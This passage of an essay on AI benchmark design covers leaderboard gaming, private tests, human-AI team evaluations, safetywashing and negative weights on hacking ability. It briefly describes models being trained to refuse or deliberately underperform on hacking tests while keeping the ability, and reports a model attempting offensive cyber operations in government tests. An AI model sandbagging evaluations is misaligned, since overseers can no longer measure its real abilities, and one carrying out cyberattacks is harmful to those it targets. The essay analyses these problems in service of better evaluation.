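The formula that combines the scores affects how much training a developer needs to reach the top. For each model on a leaderboard, Gordienko and colleagues calculated the fewest tasks its developer would have to train on to put it first, assuming the training made it the best model on each of those tasks.

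| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Typical number needed, ranking by average score | Typical number needed, ranking by average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4,507 | 24 | 13 | 22 |
| MMLU | 22 | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |

An average score lets a large gain on one task make up for weakness on several others, whereas a win rate gives a model no extra credit for winning a task by 40 points. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under the win rate, it is computationally hard to find the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because a developer doesn't need the optimal set, and a computer could check all 16.8 million subsets of 24 tasks.

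A weakness of the win rate is that adding a model can change the order of the existing ones, so a developer might do better by entering several extra models than by training on more tasks. The study measures how hard it would be to manipulate a leaderboard by training, not how often anyone does it.

### Do private tests and rotation work?

Developers can't put test questions in the training data if they don't have them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of private tests in its main index from 20% to 40%, but its announcement included no estimate of how much gaming there was or how much the change prevented.

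Comparing a model's scores on public and private items that the same people wrote in the same way could show whether it has a special advantage on the public ones. Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 public items and 70% of 500 private ones. The standard error of the difference is 2.7 points, so the ten-point gap would be strong evidence of such an advantage. With only 120 private items, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and the same gap would be much weaker evidence. Harvey has both public and private legal items, so it could publish this comparison if the two sets are equally difficult.

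A small gap wouldn't rule out training on similar tasks, because that raises both scores. Private tests do little to prevent such training, since developers usually know what the items look like. For example, Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Briefcase, its private office benchmark, which helps readers understand the test but also shows developers what to practise. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers, where the developer could in principle keep them. The solutions to CritPt, the physics benchmark, are private, so a developer who had every question would still have to work out the answers.

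Keeping test questions private stops outside researchers from looking for mistakes in them, so impossible criteria like the 17 that Harvey removed may last longer. An independent auditor who could see the questions would help.

Evaluators can also replace a test before developers have spent years trying to raise their scores on it. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September because leading models had nearly reached the maximum score. Replacing tests restores the differences between models' scores, but its effect on gaming is much harder to measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell when the index changed in October, which could mean that Moonshot had trained towards the old tests, or only that the model is weaker at the work in the new ones.

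A fair test of rotation would replace the items but keep the same kind of task. If scores fell on new items of equal difficulty, the likely cause would be memorization of the old items or overfitting to them. If the kind of task changed too, it would be unclear what caused the drop.

### Rewarding what the economy pays for

If developers will aim at whatever evaluators publish, evaluators have a reason to consider which abilities they want to see improve. Weighting tasks by economic output is an obvious option. Prices and wages reflect what many people are willing to pay for, so a designer who relies on them doesn't have to impose a personal view of what matters.

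AI companies already earn money from economically valuable work. If a bank will pay for a model that handles its accounts better, the developer has a reason to improve it even without a benchmark. A benchmark could make more difference where customers pay little compared with the benefit, as with help for family carers, support for less widely spoken languages, and safety.

The argument for economic benchmarks is stronger where buyers can't judge quality for themselves. A law firm may not discover that a system missed a clause until a deal goes wrong, so a careless system could sell for the same price as a careful one. A good test shows the firm which system is careful, so it can pay more for that one. This suggests choosing economic tasks partly by how hard it is for customers to notice mistakes, which wages and GDP don't measure.

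### Rewarding help for workers

Most benchmarks give a model a task and grade what it does alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's paper *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025) argues that this directs development towards replacing people. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, also titled *AI should not be an imitation game*, Haupt criticises this approach: "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily." The paper proposes *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI system do the task together.

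The project describes a team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is how much computing the AI may use and L is the person's time in minutes. An evaluator measures the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and the two together, f(K, L). Suppose lawyers find 70% of the risks in a set of contracts when they work alone, and they also work with two AI systems.

| | AI alone | Lawyer with AI |
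|---|---|---|
| System P | 85% | 88% |
| System Q | 80% | 93% |

A standard benchmark would rank P first, but Q might be more useful to a law firm because it shows where each finding came from, so lawyers can catch its mistakes.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such reversals can happen. Bansal and colleagues found that maximizing an AI system's accuracy on its own can make the human-AI team less effective, because people can't tell when to trust the system. How people use the system matters too. In a 2024 study of creative work, Chen and Chan found that feedback from a language model helped non-experts produce work closer in quality to experts' work, but experts did worse when the model wrote the main draft.

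Teams don't always do better than their members, though. Schmutz and colleagues found that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. *UpBench* (2025), which presents a labour-market benchmark, cites research finding that letting people give feedback to a system may reduce their trust in it even if its accuracy improves. These problems are a reason to test collaboration, since a benchmark of AI systems working alone wouldn't reveal them.

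The main practical objection is the cost of recruiting, training and paying participants. Results also vary with participants' skill. Kulveit and colleagues propose cheap tests of the AI alone for early screening, simulated people for designing the collaboration, and real participants before deployment. They warn that simulated people probably show too little of real users' biases, tiredness and variety. For a first benchmark, they suggest software problems from real projects, with some participants working alone and others with an AI. The test would also measure whether participants can later solve new problems without help, so that a system that makes people dependent on it can't get a perfect score.

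I would expect such tests to encourage more helpful systems, but they may not protect jobs.

Comparing a team's score with the AI's score alone can show that the person adds nothing, which an employer may take as a reason to cut the person's hours. Some workers in WORKBank, though, would gladly hand over their most tedious tasks. People who build a benchmark meant to help workers therefore have to ask those workers which tasks they want help with and which they want to be rid of.

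Kulveit and colleagues point out that tests of dangerous abilities often already involve people working with the model. Someone worried about biological weapons wants to know what a person could do with the model's help, and testing the model alone could greatly underestimate that.

### Rewarding safety

Evaluators could reward developers for building safer systems by giving safety tests more weight, but only if those tests measure something developers wouldn't have improved anyway. To check this, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

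Researchers have used MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment with human preferences. Scores on both correlated with models' general ability, at 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these two benchmarks behaved much like additional ability tests. MT-Bench scores also had a correlation of 0.80 with the amount of computing used to train the models. A developer could therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

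A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capability. A more capable medical system may make fewer dangerous mistakes, which benefits patients whatever the cause. But developers already have strong reasons to build more capable models, so an extra reward for the same improvement achieves little. A low correlation doesn't by itself make a safety test useful, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a test that produced random scores would also have one.

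Desai and colleagues found that the bias test BBQ is closer to a reasoning test. If an index gave BBQ a large weight, developers might improve reasoning and leave other kinds of bias as they were. Before giving a safety test any weight, an evaluator should check that its scores change when a model is made safer, and change much less when a model is only made more capable.

### Abilities where a lower score is better

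Society may want developers to make models less capable in some areas. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, which would leave the company little control over its use, and did not want the release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

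Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of flaws that the model failed to exploit, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model is therefore less dangerous than it could have been but still much better at hacking than the one before it. Comparing it with a similar version trained without the cuts shows their effect more clearly than a single low score would. Both versions' scores on ordinary coding would help show whether the cuts also reduced that ability.

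An index that leaves out hacking can still lead developers to improve it, because the same training can improve both coding and hacking. Suppose, in Haupt and colleagues' model, that a weight of 1 on coding raises coding by 4 points and hacking by 3, while a weight of 1 on hacking raises hacking by 4 points and coding by 3. Adding a weight of −0.5 on hacking to the weight of 1 on coding would reduce the coding gain from 4 points to 2.5 and the hacking gain from 3 points to 1.

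Negative weights are easy to game, however. A developer can lower a hacking score by training the model to refuse or to underperform on the test, without removing the ability, so testers need to try to get the model's best performance. A government learns more from how far a model gets in an attack than from how often it refuses. In joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, NIST found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

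People also disagree about which direction is better. Moonshot argues that open models can help organizations find flaws in their own software, including old, neglected systems. GDPx values cybersecurity ability, so the same cuts could lower a model's ranking on it. A rule may work better than a weight in such cases, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about restricting activities suggests. China proposed such a rule in October, with draft export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws.

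### Should evaluators try to steer at all?

An evaluator might prefer to stay neutral about what developers should build. A benchmark designed to push developers in a good direction may measure their systems' abilities less accurately, and readers who disagree with the designer's aims would also have a reason to distrust the scores.

Developers respond to the incentives a published benchmark creates, whether or not its designer intended or considered them. Equal weights reward progress on the items that are easiest to improve, and a benchmark made of tasks that are convenient to test rewards the abilities those tasks require. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about tests of AI working alone. They want to keep those tests, but object to treating what the tests measure as the only thing worth measuring.

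The objection is right about the scores themselves, which an evaluator must not change to encourage anything. If the evaluator publishes the scores separately, a reader who wants a description can ignore weights chosen as an incentive.

Evaluators can separate the two jobs further by borrowing Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea of giving different tasks to different workers. A public benchmark can be the target, weighted to reflect what its designers want developers to improve. A second set of new tasks from the same domain, that evaluators don't announce in advance or use for a ranking, can be the measurement. If scores rise by 20 points on the public benchmark but only 5 on the new tasks, most of the improvement probably won't carry over to the work the benchmark was supposed to represent.
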